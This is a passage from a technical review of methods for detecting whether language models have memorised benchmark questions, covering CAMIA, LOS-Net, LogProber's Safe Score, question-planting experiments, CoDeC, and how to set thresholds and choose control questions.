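CAMIA (Context-Aware Membership Inference Attack) keeps the tokens in their original order and measures how surprise changes through the text. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) argue that memorisation shows up most where the preceding words leave many continuations open, and that later in a text the context helps the model predict seen and unseen texts alike. On scientific papers, the average surprise of seen and unseen texts differed clearly over the first 100 tokens but overlapped heavily over the last 100.

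The first signal, the cut-off loss, is therefore the average surprise of only the first T tokens:

(s₁ + … + s_T) / T

The slope signal is the slope of the straight line that best fits those surprises. With t̄ for the average position and s̄ for the average surprise over the first T tokens, it is

Σ(t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

A steeper fall in surprise suggests memorisation. In one pair of web texts, the slope was −0.014 nats per token for the seen text and −0.000 for the unseen one. In the ten-token examples, it is −0.39 for the recalled text and 0 for the steady one. If the recalled text's surprising tokens came at the end, the slope would be +0.39, but the Safe Score would not change. Of these signals, the slope is closest to the original idea of a flattening curve, because the running total of surprise flattens as the surprise per token falls.

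CAMIA also measures the share of tokens whose surprise is below a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed value, the average surprise of the whole text, or the average of the tokens so far. This share is useful when a few extreme values distort the average. In one training text, a switch from English to Bulgarian caused a surprise of 484.2 nats at a single token and raised the text's average to 9.33. With a fixed threshold of 1 nat, the share is 80% for the recalled text and zero for the steady one. Like the Safe Score, it hardly depends on the size of the few big surprises.

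Two signals measure how irregularly the surprise fluctuates from token to token. Approximate entropy compares short stretches of the sequence. For every stretch of m consecutive surprises, it finds the share of all such stretches that match it to within a tolerance r at each position. If Φₘ is the average logarithm of these shares, then

approximate entropy = Φₘ − Φₘ₊₁

The value is low when stretches that match for m tokens usually also match at the next one. Lempel–Ziv complexity cuts the sequence into segments that have not occurred before and counts them, so a repetitive sequence has a low value. Chang and colleagues expect both measures to be lower for training text because the model's predictions are more consistent on it. This is only a tendency, since the steady text does not fluctuate at all.

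CAMIA corrects for repetitive text by dividing the average surprise by the share of distinct tokens. In the earlier sequence "17817817817817817", only 3 of the 17 digits are distinct. If each digit is one token, the correction multiplies the average surprise by 5.7, so the sequence looks much less familiar. On program code, where repetition is common, the correction raised the share of training texts that could be identified using a small Pythia model's loss from 23% to 63%, with false alarms on 1% of unseen texts.

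The last signal is the drop in surprisal when the model processes the same text a second time. The drop is large for an unseen text and smaller for one the model has memorised. The audit by Lau and colleagues uses a similar contrast, but with excerpts from other documents.

To combine the signals, Chang and colleagues collect texts known to be unseen. For each signal, they compute a p-value, which is the share of these texts that look at least as familiar as the suspect text. They then add up either the p-values (Edgington's method) or ln[p/(1 − p)] for each p-value (George's method). A low total suggests that the suspect text was in the training data.

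The CAMIA paper tested the method on MIMIR, a benchmark of texts from inside and outside the training data of the Pythia models. The table shows the percentage of training texts that each method identified in Pythia-deduped 2.8B at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where random guessing would identify 1%. The "wording alone" column comes from a classifier that used only the words of the texts and never queried the model.

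| Source of texts | Wording alone | Average loss | Min-K% | CAMIA (Edgington) | CAMIA (George) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.0 | 14.9 | 20.1 | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| Program code (GitHub) | 32.1 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 0.0 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
| Wikipedia | 0.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Forum posts (HackerNews) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
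| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

CAMIA's main result is an improvement from 20.1% to 32.0% on scientific papers, but this depends on how it combines its signals. Edgington's method gives 23.9%, and it did worse than the plain average on medical papers and Wikipedia. On a seventh source, mathematics exercises, Min-K% scored 46.8% and CAMIA 26.5%. That comparison means little, because there were only 178 texts and the classifier that used wording alone reached 66%.

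These tests also used a favourable selection of unseen texts. MIMIR included an unseen text only if less than 20% of its 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive units) also occurred in the training data. With 13-grams and the same 20% limit, CAMIA's result on scientific papers fell from 23.9% to 4.0%. When the limit was 80%, it fell to 0.4%, and neither CAMIA nor the other methods did better than guessing. Questions from one benchmark often share phrases and a fixed format, so the harder selections are probably closer to the task of telling a leaked question from an unleaked one. But a leaked question may have many copies in the training data and so leave a stronger trace than a typical document.

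Chang and colleagues also tested single signals in 2024, which gives some evidence on whether the curve's shape is more useful than its height. On Pythia-deduped 2.8B, the slope over the first 800 tokens identified 24.0% of the medical papers, while the cut-off loss over the first 200 identified 21.0%. The cut-off loss did better on the other five sources, including program code (58.6% to 42.5%) and scientific papers (32.8% to 27.8%). Shape alone was therefore usually the weaker signal, at least in long documents and when summarised by a single straight line.

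How well a signal worked depended mainly on how much the model had memorised. For program code, the average surprise of seen and unseen texts differed by 1.10 nats per token, and CAMIA did well. For forum posts and web pages, the difference was only about 0.1 nats per token, and no method identified more than 8% of the training texts.

CAMIA does not transfer directly to benchmark questions. A typical question is shorter than 200 tokens, so its cut-off loss over a 200-token window is the same as its average loss, and a slope fitted to 30 or 40 tokens depends heavily on the first few. An auditor could use a shorter window but would have to test it. Neither Yax and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues compared LogProber with CAMIA.

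### LOS-Net: learning from the full distribution

A curve records only the probability of the token that came next. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, point out that the same probability can mean different things. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be the most likely of hundreds of unlikely candidates, or a distant second to a token with a probability of 0.9. The surprise is 2.3 nats in both cases, although the model was uncertain in the first and strongly favoured another token in the second.

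The LOS-Net detector is a small neural network with about a million parameters. At each position it receives the 1,000 highest probabilities in sorted order, and the probability and rank of the actual token. It learns from labelled examples to distinguish seen from unseen texts, so nobody has to choose a formula in advance.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also show that the hand-made formulas share a form. Each one scores every token, keeps only the tokens that pass some test, and adds up the result. The average loss keeps all tokens, while Min-K% keeps only the least probable ones. The area behind the Safe Score also has this form, keeping every token and giving each a weight that depends on its rank. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that a network with LOS-Net's design can approximate any formula of this kind as closely as desired, on average over the possible inputs. Suitable parameters therefore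 exist, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

BookMIA contains excerpts from well-known books that were probably in the training data and from books published after 2023. On this dataset, LOS-Net had an AUROC of 0.91 for LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.76 for the average loss and 0.75 for Min-K%. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 over four models, and it scored higher than both other methods on every model.

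A version of LOS-Net that was given only the actual tokens' probabilities and ranks did worse than the full network, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88. On three of the four models, it was also slightly worse than average loss. Since this version had all the information in a log-probability curve, plus the ranks, its weak results suggest that a cleverer formula for the curve may not gain much, and that much of LOS-Net's advantage comes from the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position. However, more training examples might have helped the restricted version.

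The BookMIA results probably overstate how well LOS-Net detects memorisation, because the seen books are older than the unseen ones and a trained network can learn to use that difference. Bar-Shalom and colleagues kept all excerpts from a book on the same side of the train-test split, which prevents the network from recognising individual books but still lets it use their age. Chang and colleagues report that a classifier that never queried the model reached an AUROC of 0.987 on WikiMIA, a similar set of Wikipedia articles divided by date, and they left the set out of their tests for that reason.

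LOS-Net also needs labelled examples of seen and unseen texts, which are hard to get for a model with secret training data. Training it on one model and using it to test another partly avoids this problem. In 10 of 12 such transfers on BookMIA, it beat the methods that use only the model under test. An auditor could train it on a model with public data and apply it to a less open one, if that second model returns probabilities for the question's text.

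A much simpler method came close to LOS-Net on BookMIA. It subtracts a second model's surprise from that of the model under test. The second model can be, for example, a much smaller one from the same family. Morris and colleagues define memorisation in a similar way. The method's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.95, and on Pythia-12B it scored 0.92 against LOS-Net's 0.89. It needs no labelled examples, but it depends on a suitable second model. When Chang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter StableLM model as the reference for Pythia-deduped 2.8B, the method identified only 5.9% of the scientific papers, fewer than the plain average loss did.

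## Testing the score on questions known to be in the training data

The published evidence for LogProber comes from its inventors. Yax and colleagues compared famous puzzles with newly written ones, then included the new ones in a model's fine-tuning data. In 2025 they added a larger fine-tuning test with questions from two benchmarks.

### Famous puzzles and rewritten ones

The Cognitive Reflection Test is so widely quoted that its items are almost certainly in the training data of any model trained on web text. Yax and colleagues tested Llama 1 7B on seven of these items and on seven rewritten versions that keep the logic but change the story. For example, lily pads that double in area every day become a spreading wildfire, and a man who trades a pig becomes a woman who trades a car. The rewritten versions are newer than the model, so it could not have trained on them.

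The mean Safe Score was −0.40 for the classic items and 2.64 for the rewritten ones, which means the area under the sorted curve was typically about 21 times as large for the rewritten items. With the 2024 exponential fit, the three items that appeared first and have circulated most widely showed the strongest signs of memorisation, as one would expect if the score reflects exposure.

But the two groups also differ in wording, and some of the rewritten items are awkward. One puts the euro sign after the number, another has "40hours" without a space, and in a third a runner "arrives both at the 100th highest and the 100th lowest position". Any model would assign somewhat lower probabilities to these phrases than to ordinary wording. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the rewritten items are slightly shorter (about 29 words on average, against 32), which should lower their scores.

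Awkward wording can raise the scores of the rewritten items, but it can't explain why the classic ones score so low. If every token in a 40-token question were equally surprising, a score of −0.40 would mean 0.03 nats per token, or a probability of about 97% for each. Surprise varies between tokens in real questions, but the model must still have predicted most of them almost perfectly. Memorisation is the likely reason, although the gap of about 3 between the two groups' scores probably exaggerates its effect.

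### Planting the rewritten puzzles

Planting known text in a model's training data is an established way to measure memorisation. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes doing this with artificial strings, called canaries, and reports using the approach on Google's Smart Compose, a model trained on billions of sequences.

Yax and colleagues used planting to get around the wording problem. They scored the same seven rewritten puzzles in two versions of Llama 7B, both fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with responses. For one version, they also added ten copies of each puzzle with its answer to the training data, and trained the model to predict the tokens of both the puzzle and the answer. Over three passes through the data, this model was trained on each puzzle 30 times.

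The puzzles had a mean Safe Score of 2.98 in the version trained without them and −0.83 in the version trained with them. Both versions were tested on the same text, so wording can't account for the difference. The planted puzzles made up only about 0.13% of the training data, or 70 examples among 52,000.

The version trained on Alpaca alone was a useful control. The rewritten puzzles averaged 2.64 in the original Llama, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to have raised their mean by 0.34. Comparing the planted model with the original would have mixed this change with the effect of planting the puzzles.

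Once planted, the rewritten puzzles scored even lower than the classic ones had in the original model. Timing is probably part of the reason. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models from scratch and planted text at different stages of training. When they planted it only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised it. The model memorised more when they planted the text only in the last quarter than when they spread the same text over the whole run. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so a question planted then probably leaves a stronger trace than one on a web page used early in pretraining.

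The main weakness of the puzzle experiment is that all seven rewritten puzzles went into the training data. Training on seven puzzles of this type might make any similar puzzle easier to predict, and without held-out puzzles the experiment can't separate that effect from memory of the exact texts. Seven puzzles are also too few to measure a detection rate. Even if the method had flagged all seven, the true rate could be as low as 65% (the lower limit at 95% confidence).

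### Planting benchmark questions

The 2025 experiment is larger and has held-out questions. Yax and colleagues took 100 questions from the MMLU test set, made 100 copies of each with its answer, and mixed them with 10,000 examples from MMLU's training portion. They used QLoRA to fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model on this mixture for five epochs (full passes through the data), and kept another 100 test questions out of the training data. They did the same with BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, taking the 10,000 background examples from MBXP, another coding dataset.

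The table shows how well LogProber separated the planted questions from the held-out ones at two learning rates, 5e-4 (0.0005) and 5e-5 (0.00005).

| Benchmark | Learning rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5e-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | 5e-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| BigCodeBench | 5e-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BigCodeBench | 5e-5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On MMLU at the lower of these rates, 5e-5, LogProber flagged 95 of the 100 planted questions and none of the held-out ones. At 5e-6, it missed most of the planted questions.

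This design's best feature is that the held-out questions come from the same benchmark as the planted ones. If LogProber were responding to MMLU's subject matter or format, it would have flagged some of the held-out questions too, but it flagged none of the 100. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, which would mean about 300 wrong flags in a benchmark of 10,000 clean questions.

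The Safe Score rises with length, so the perfect precision on BigCodeBench means less than it seems to. An unseen 200-token problem with a steady surprise of 2 nats per token would score 5.3, so it has almost no chance of falling below the threshold of 1. For the same reason, the high recall indicates very strong memorisation. With equal surprise at every token, a 200-token problem scores below 1 only if the model gives each token a probability of at least 97%.

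### How heavy the dose was

With 100 copies and five epochs, the model was trained on each planted question 500 times, and the copies made up half of all training examples. Questions that leak from the web would rarely be repeated so often or make up so much of the training data.

At this dose, even a simple detector would probably have worked. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how detection varied with the number of copies of a question in the training data, using an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. On MMLU, average surprise had an AUROC of 0.532 for questions planted once, barely better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.720 at 16 copies and 1.000 at 64 or 256. Yax and colleagues compared LogProber with CDD, which uses generated answers, on the benchmarks, so their results don't show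 whether the Safe Score improves on plain average surprise.

MMLU had also been public for years before Qwen2.5 was released, so the "unseen" questions are only known to be absent from the fine-tuning data. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) used a detector that checks whether a model can reproduce a question's answer options, and it flagged more than 35% of MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B. LogProber flagged none of the 100 held-out MMLU questions it was tested on in a model from the same family.

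One explanation is that the option-based detector raises many false alarms. It made mistakes on MMLU in controlled tests by Hidayat and colleagues, and its results depend on how long the options are. Another is that the model did see many of these questions in pretraining, but too few times to produce a Safe Score below 1. In that case LogProber would miss most ordinary leaks. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures only the effect of 500 additional exposures.

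The comparison model trained on neither group of test questions. It also trained on 10,000 examples instead of 20,000, so with the same batch size and number of epochs it took half as many training steps. This matters little when comparing planted and held-out questions within one model, but it makes differences between the two models harder to interpret.

It is also unclear which model Yax and colleagues used. Their appendix describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its heading and figure captions name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They chose QLoRA because the model was much larger than the Llama 7B model in their other experiments, and this reason fits only the 32B version. The difference matters because larger models tend to memorise text after fewer repetitions, as Wei and colleagues found when they compared the 1B and 8B Hubble models.

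The threshold of 1 is close to the midpoints between the group means in the two puzzle comparisons (1.12 and 1.08). The table is a fair test of the threshold if Yax and colleagues fixed it before running the benchmark test, but the accuracies are probably somewhat too high if they used the benchmark results to choose it.

### No independent test of the Safe Score

No one else appears to have published a test of the Safe Score, and no published audit appears to use it. The closest work is *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks* (Mathis, 2025), which tests the older exponential fit. Mathis took the method from an earlier paper by Yax, Anlló and Palminteri and called it "Conta Traces".

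Mathis used 50 mathematics problems that already appeared word for word in OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages in the training data of all four models tested. Another 50 problems, unseen by the models, came from offline German textbooks, recent online posts and Mathis's own writing, and matched the first 50 in type and difficulty. Mathis tuned each detector on 70 of the 100 problems and tested it on the other 30.

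The exponential fit did no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 0.53 on DeepSeekMath 7B, 0.60 on Llemma 7B, 0.30 on OLMo 7B, 0.40 on OLMo 2 13B, and 0.50 when Mathis pooled the models. Of all the detectors, Min-K% had the best pooled accuracy, at 0.56, but none beat guessing by a statistically significant margin.

These results suggest that LogProber may miss natural leaks, but they don't refute it. With 30 test problems per model, the margin of error is about 0.18 in either direction, so a modest ability to detect leaks could have gone unnoticed. The models may also have remembered little. They solved only 6 to 12 percentage points more of the seen problems than of the unseen ones, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. Mathis also tried fitting the curve to answers as well as questions, which departs from the original method. Still, the contrast with the near-perfect benchmark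 results suggests that LogProber's success after 500 exposures in fine-tuning is weak evidence that it can detect problems a model saw a few times in pretraining.

### A procedure for planting questions

A better test would measure how detection changes with the dose. It could run as follows:

1. Collect at least 200 questions of the kind to be audited and remove near-duplicates. Score them in the starting model, and set aside any that already look memorised.
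2. Split the remaining questions at random into a planted group and a held-out group.
3. Give each planted question a random number of copies, for example 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256.
4. Train one copy of the model on ordinary background text plus the planted questions. Train a clean copy on the same background text, in the same order and for the same number of steps, with other text in place of the questions.
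5. Write down the scoring formula, the treatment of the first token and the threshold before looking at any results.
6. Score every question in both models. Report recall separately for each number of copies, and the false-alarm rate for the held-out questions.

Hidayat and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered wrongly, and chose 600 of these with above-average perplexity. They added 300 to the training data and trained for ten epochs, which is far less than 500 exposures. Their filter makes the labels more reliable because it lowers the risk that the model had seen the questions before. However, it selects hard, unusual questions, and a detector may behave differently on these than on the rest of a benchmark.

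The random split ensures that the two groups differ only by chance. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows how badly a test can go wrong without one. When the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, a classifier that used only the wording could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.95. When the texts came from a random split of one collection, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Such a classifier takes little effort to run and would have been a useful check on the classic and rewritten puzzles if there had been more of them.

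The Hubble models are a good template for choosing the number of copies. Wei and colleagues assigned each test question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies at random, with fewer questions at the higher counts. All the planted text made up only 0.08% of their 100-billion-token training set. They kept the share low partly because earlier experiments had shown that a model's general performance can suffer when repeated text exceeds 3% of the data.

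A fine-tuning test can stay below that level too. Suppose an auditor plants 40 questions once, 30 four times, 20 sixteen times, 8 sixty-four times and 2 two hundred and fifty-six times. This adds 1,504 examples, which is 2.8% of the total if the background set is the size of Alpaca. The auditor should train for a single epoch, because with five epochs even a question with one copy gets five exposures. Two questions are too few to estimate recall at 256 copies, but they show whether the code works, since any reasonable detector should find them.

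The doses that matter most need the most questions. If recall is r in a group of n planted questions, its standard error is roughly

√(r(1 − r) / n)

For a recall of 0.5, the standard error is 0.08 with 40 questions and 0.05 with 100. An auditor who cares mainly about single exposures should therefore plant more questions once each rather than add copies of the same ones.

The clean copy shows how the scores would have changed without the planted questions. Let P and H be the mean scores of the planted and held-out questions, with the subscript 1 for the contaminated model and 0 for the clean copy. The effect of planting is then

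D = (P₁ − H₁) − (P₀ − H₀)

Suppose the planted questions average 0.9 and the held-out questions 2.8 in the contaminated model, a gap of −1.9. If the averages in the clean copy are 2.6 and 2.9, then −0.3 of that gap exists without contamination, and D is −1.9 − (−0.3) = −1.6.

Shihab and colleagues used this comparison in a small model, Pythia-160M. They planted four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, held back another 200, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, each with its own clean copy of the model. The score was average surprise. The effect of exact copies averaged 1.01 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.76 if the scores followed a normal distribution. The effect was 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled word order. Planting only the answers at first appeared to produce a gap of 0.19, but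 the clean models had the same gap, so planting had not caused it.

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the auditor from choosing whichever value best separates the two groups. If the threshold needs tuning, the auditor can tune it on one part of the questions and test it on the rest. Shihab and colleagues used three separate parts, one to train the score, one to estimate how well it works and one for the final test.

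The training setup should also match the real case as closely as possible, since *The Secret Sharer* warns that each training choice can change how much a model memorises. An outside auditor can usually only fine-tune a finished model, which probably makes detection look easier than it would be after a leak in pretraining. Developers can do better by planting a few test questions in the real training run, a method Wei and colleagues propose and call spiking. In their simulations, ten planted examples were enough to convert a simple score, such as average surprise, into a well-calibrated probability of contamination.

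## Setting a threshold and ruling out false alarms

Yax and colleagues acknowledge that a Safe Score is hard to interpret by itself and has to be compared with the scores of other texts, so an auditor needs to know how unseen questions score. They chose a threshold of 1 because it worked well in almost all their experiments, but it may not work for another benchmark or model.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

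Longer questions get higher scores, so a threshold that suits short puzzles will miss memorised programming tasks. Scores also depend on the model. The area behind the Safe Score is proportional to the surprises, so if one model's surprise is 20% lower than another's at every token, its scores are 0.22 lower. If its surprise is half as large, its scores are 0.69 lower. A question that neither model has seen could then score 1.5 with the weaker model and 0.81 with the stronger one, so a threshold of 1 would wrongly flag it for the stronger model. Ordinary fine-tuning can also shift the scores, as it did for the rewritten puzzles.

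Deriving the threshold from matched controls is safer. The auditor collects, say, 200 questions that are similar to the benchmark's but that the model cannot have seen, scores them with the model under test, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. About 5% of other unseen questions should then score at or below it, though with only 200 controls the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 8%. The auditor needs to repeat the procedure for each model and benchmark.

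This false-alarm rate applies to the suspect questions only if they resemble the controls in everything except exposure. The ideal comparison would be with an identical model trained without the suspect question. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can make this comparison for a large model, because outsiders don't know exactly what is in the training data and retraining costs too much. They conclude that membership inference cannot prove to a third party, such as a court, that a model was trained on someone's data.

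Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from canaries, watermarked training data and the extraction of training text. Canaries suit benchmarks whose makers plan ahead. The maker can draw 100 random strings, publish one with the questions and keep the other 99 secret. A model that was never exposed to the published string has only a 1% chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. This false-alarm rate is known exactly because the strings differ only by a random draw. For benchmarks without canaries, the auditor has to work with imperfect controls.

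### What makes unseen questions look familiar

Repetition can flatten a curve without memorisation, as in the earlier sequence "17817817817817817". Yax and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in practice such questions still get higher Safe Scores than contaminated ones because their curves take longer to level off. They give no figures, and a question can score higher than a contaminated one and still fall below the threshold. Suppose that each digit is one token, that the first four have a surprise of 2.3 nats each (a one-in-ten guess) and that the other thirteen have 0.1 nats each. The digits then score 0.79, well above the planted puzzles' average of −0.83, but a threshold of 1 would still flag them unless the surrounding words raised the score enough. A good control is a new sequence with the same pattern, such as "29429429429429429". If it scores about the same, repetition explains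 the result.

Templates and stock phrases cause a similar problem. Many benchmarks repeat wording such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and some generate all their questions from a few templates. For example, a 30-token question might have 25 tokens from a template that the model predicts well, with a surprise of 0.05 nats each, and five tokens for new names and numbers, with 3 nats each. Its Safe Score is 0.81, so the method flags the question even though the model predicted none of its specific details well. Sorting causes this error by giving the most surprising tokens the least weight. The auditor can check for it by looking at the surprise of the names and numbers alone.

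A model can learn a template legitimately, for example from a benchmark's official training questions. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unseen items that are similar to training examples. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorised group of similar items, but not which items in the group the model trained on. LogProber raised no false alarms on held-out MMLU questions, but this is only limited evidence that it would avoid them on templated questions, because MMLU questions vary much more in wording. Yax and colleagues did not test LogProber on models trained on close variants of the suspect questions.

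Some questions quote older texts. A reading-comprehension benchmark may take its passages from Wikipedia or news sites, which most models were trained on whether or not they have seen the questions. This may be why Li found that such passages looked memorised. The auditor should give the model the passage but add up the surprise only over the question that follows. The passage makes the question easier to predict, so the controls should include passages too.

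A stronger model can also predict details that a weaker one cannot. If a history question mentions a treaty and the city where it was signed, a model that knows the history may give the city's name a high probability without having seen the question. A high probability on an invented detail is therefore better evidence of memorisation than a high probability on a fact.

### Choosing comparison questions

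Rewriting the suspect questions keeps their subject and difficulty the same but changes their wording, and log-probability measures how predictable the wording is. Awkward rewriting makes the originals look more familiar by comparison and can cause false alarms. Rewriting by a language model can hide a leak, because language models tend to choose probable words and the new version may be easier to predict than the original. A model that has memorised the original may also assign the rewritten version a higher log-probability, which further narrows the gap between the two versions.

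Using newer questions of the same kind avoids the need to rewrite any, and the model cannot have trained on questions that appeared after its release. But such questions can be scarce. When *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models, the only established benchmark it could use as unseen data was the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Newer questions may also be harder, cover different topics or follow a new format.

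The auditor can instead score the same questions with another model, which removes differences in wording. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* recommends a model known not to have seen the benchmark, such as an older one, and preferably one of similar size and architecture. These aims conflict because the models most certain not to have seen the benchmark are usually old and weak. A newer model will predict nearly everything better, so the sign of memorisation is a few questions on which its advantage is much larger than on the rest of the benchmark. If the newer model has memorised the whole benchmark, no questions will stand out in this way. For a fine-tuned model, the natural comparison is its own base version.

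Shihab and colleagues count suspect and control questions as matched only if a classifier given just the wording cannot distinguish the two groups. If it can, a detector could separate them in the same way, and the result would look like memorisation. In their later experiments, they accepted two groups only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's AUROC was at most 0.55. If the AUROC is exactly 0.50, meeting this limit requires roughly 260 test questions in each group.

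All six settings in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections failed this check, with an AUROC of about 0.95. No other result revealed the problem. The detectors performed about as well as predicted, and false alarms stayed below 5% in trials without seen texts. Those trials compared unseen texts with other unseen texts from the same collection, so they could not reveal a mismatch between collections.

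Shihab and colleagues also count near-duplicates and paraphrases as one item. A thousand questions generated from 20 templates may therefore provide little more evidence than 20 independent questions.

The number of controls can also affect the false-alarm rate. *Excess Separability* (2026) tests for contamination using a model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. With one natural way of scoring, its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.99 depending on the size of the control set. A correction removed this bias in simulations, but on real text the correction varied widely between random splits. Accounting for that variation raised an apparently significant p-value of 0.0075 to 0.0745. An audit based on log-probability curves faces the same risk if it treats the average score of a few dozen controls as exact.

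### Using the benchmark as its own context

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), the method introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, needs no separate controls. It compares a model's predictions of a question with and without another item from the same benchmark in front. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The method works as follows:

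1. Feed a question to the model and compute the average log-probability of its tokens.
2. Pick another item from the same dataset at random, put it in front of the question and compute the average again, over the question's tokens only. Leave out the question's first ten tokens, where the switch between texts can distort the result.
3. Subtract the average without context from the average with context. Repeat with five random choices of context and take the mean difference.
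4. Do this for every question in the dataset. The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which the mean difference is negative, meaning that the context made the predictions worse.

CoDeC relies on the same effect as the text-only audit by Lau and colleagues. The added item shows the model the dataset's typical format, vocabulary and style. This usually helps unless the model already learned them in training.

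CoDeC's AUROC was 99.9% over 13 models with known training data, compared with 75.7% for average loss and 78.5% for Min-K%. This AUROC is the chance that a random seen dataset scores higher than a random unseen one, so it doesn't measure how well the method identifies individual questions. The seen and unseen datasets also differed in kind. The seen ones included Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, three books and a company's chat log. Fine-tuning gives better evidence because it compares the same dataset before and after training. Training on a dataset raised its CoDeC score above 90% in all four models tested.

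The CoDeC paper treats scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as unclear. These limits vary less between models than a limit on raw surprise would, because each model provides its own baseline. Scores also depend on the dataset. When items have little in common, the context is mostly noise, and a dataset the model has never seen can score up to 60%. A dataset of near-identical items gets a low score even if the model has trained on it. Labels such as "Question:" can also lower the score if they were not in the training text, so the auditor should use only the question.

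CoDeC fails on some models. It gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, a score above 99% on every dataset. The model's training for chat and reasoning had made it so poor at continuing plain text that its predictions got worse even when the context was an exact copy of the text.

A high CoDeC score does not prove that a benchmark was in the training data. After the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, the questions left out of training also scored high. Training on closely related data can raise the score too. CoDeC therefore measures familiarity with a type of question, whereas LogProber aims to detect memory of a particular wording. An auditor can use both, because a low Safe Score is more convincing if the benchmark's other questions do not look familiar.

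### An independent test on 25 models

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods, but not LogProber, on 25 models and datasets whose role in training was known. The methods gave the correct result in 201 of 335 audits, or 60%.

| Method | Correct audits | Main cause of errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | Poorly matched comparison texts, and missed training on small datasets |
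| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | Too little text to generate realistic comparison texts |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Similar scores for seen and unseen parts of the same dataset |

These totals count CoDeC's unclear results as incorrect.

LLM Dataset Inference computes several membership scores for every text in a suspect set and an unseen comparison set. It uses half of the texts to learn how to combine the scores, then runs a statistical test on the other half. On Pythia models, with well-matched comparison texts, it was right in 28 of 32 audits. It did worse on three models from the open OLMo 2 family. These had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions, but wrongly flagged those of MMLU and DROP in all three models. Zarzecki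 and colleagues used each benchmark's official test questions as the comparison set, and suggest that these differed from the training questions in difficulty or style. If so, even a benchmark's own test questions can be poor controls for its training questions.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to generate comparison texts, so it doesn't need unseen ones. With only 2,000 texts per dataset, the generated passages were so unrealistic that a classifier could tell them from real ones by wording alone, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The method was right in 12 of 32 audits on Pythia models, fewer than the 16 it would have got right by always answering "not trained". When Zarzecki and colleagues used passages from a generator trained on far more text, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct audits rose to 23. This is good evidence that the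 poor match between suspect and comparison texts was a large part of the problem.

CoDeC flagged every Pile dataset in the Pythia test, both the parts used for training and the parts held back. On average, its scores separated training sources from unrelated benchmarks, as the original paper found. But Zarzecki and colleagues needed it to separate parts of the same dataset, which it cannot do reliably. For OLMo 2, CoDeC was right in 9 of 18 audits and LLM Dataset Inference in 12, while answering "not trained" every time would have been right in 15.

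The tests used default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results. LogProber does not need a generator and scores one question at a time, so it would not fail in all the same ways. But its threshold has to come from comparison questions, and poorly matched ones would make its results misleading, as they did for LLM Dataset Inference.

### A verdict on one question or on a benchmark

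Deciding whether a model has seen one particular question is much harder than deciding whether it has seen some part of a benchmark. How much harder depends on how far the scores of seen and unseen questions differ. Shihab and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call efficacy:

e = |mean score of seen questions − mean score of unseen questions| / standard deviation of unseen questions

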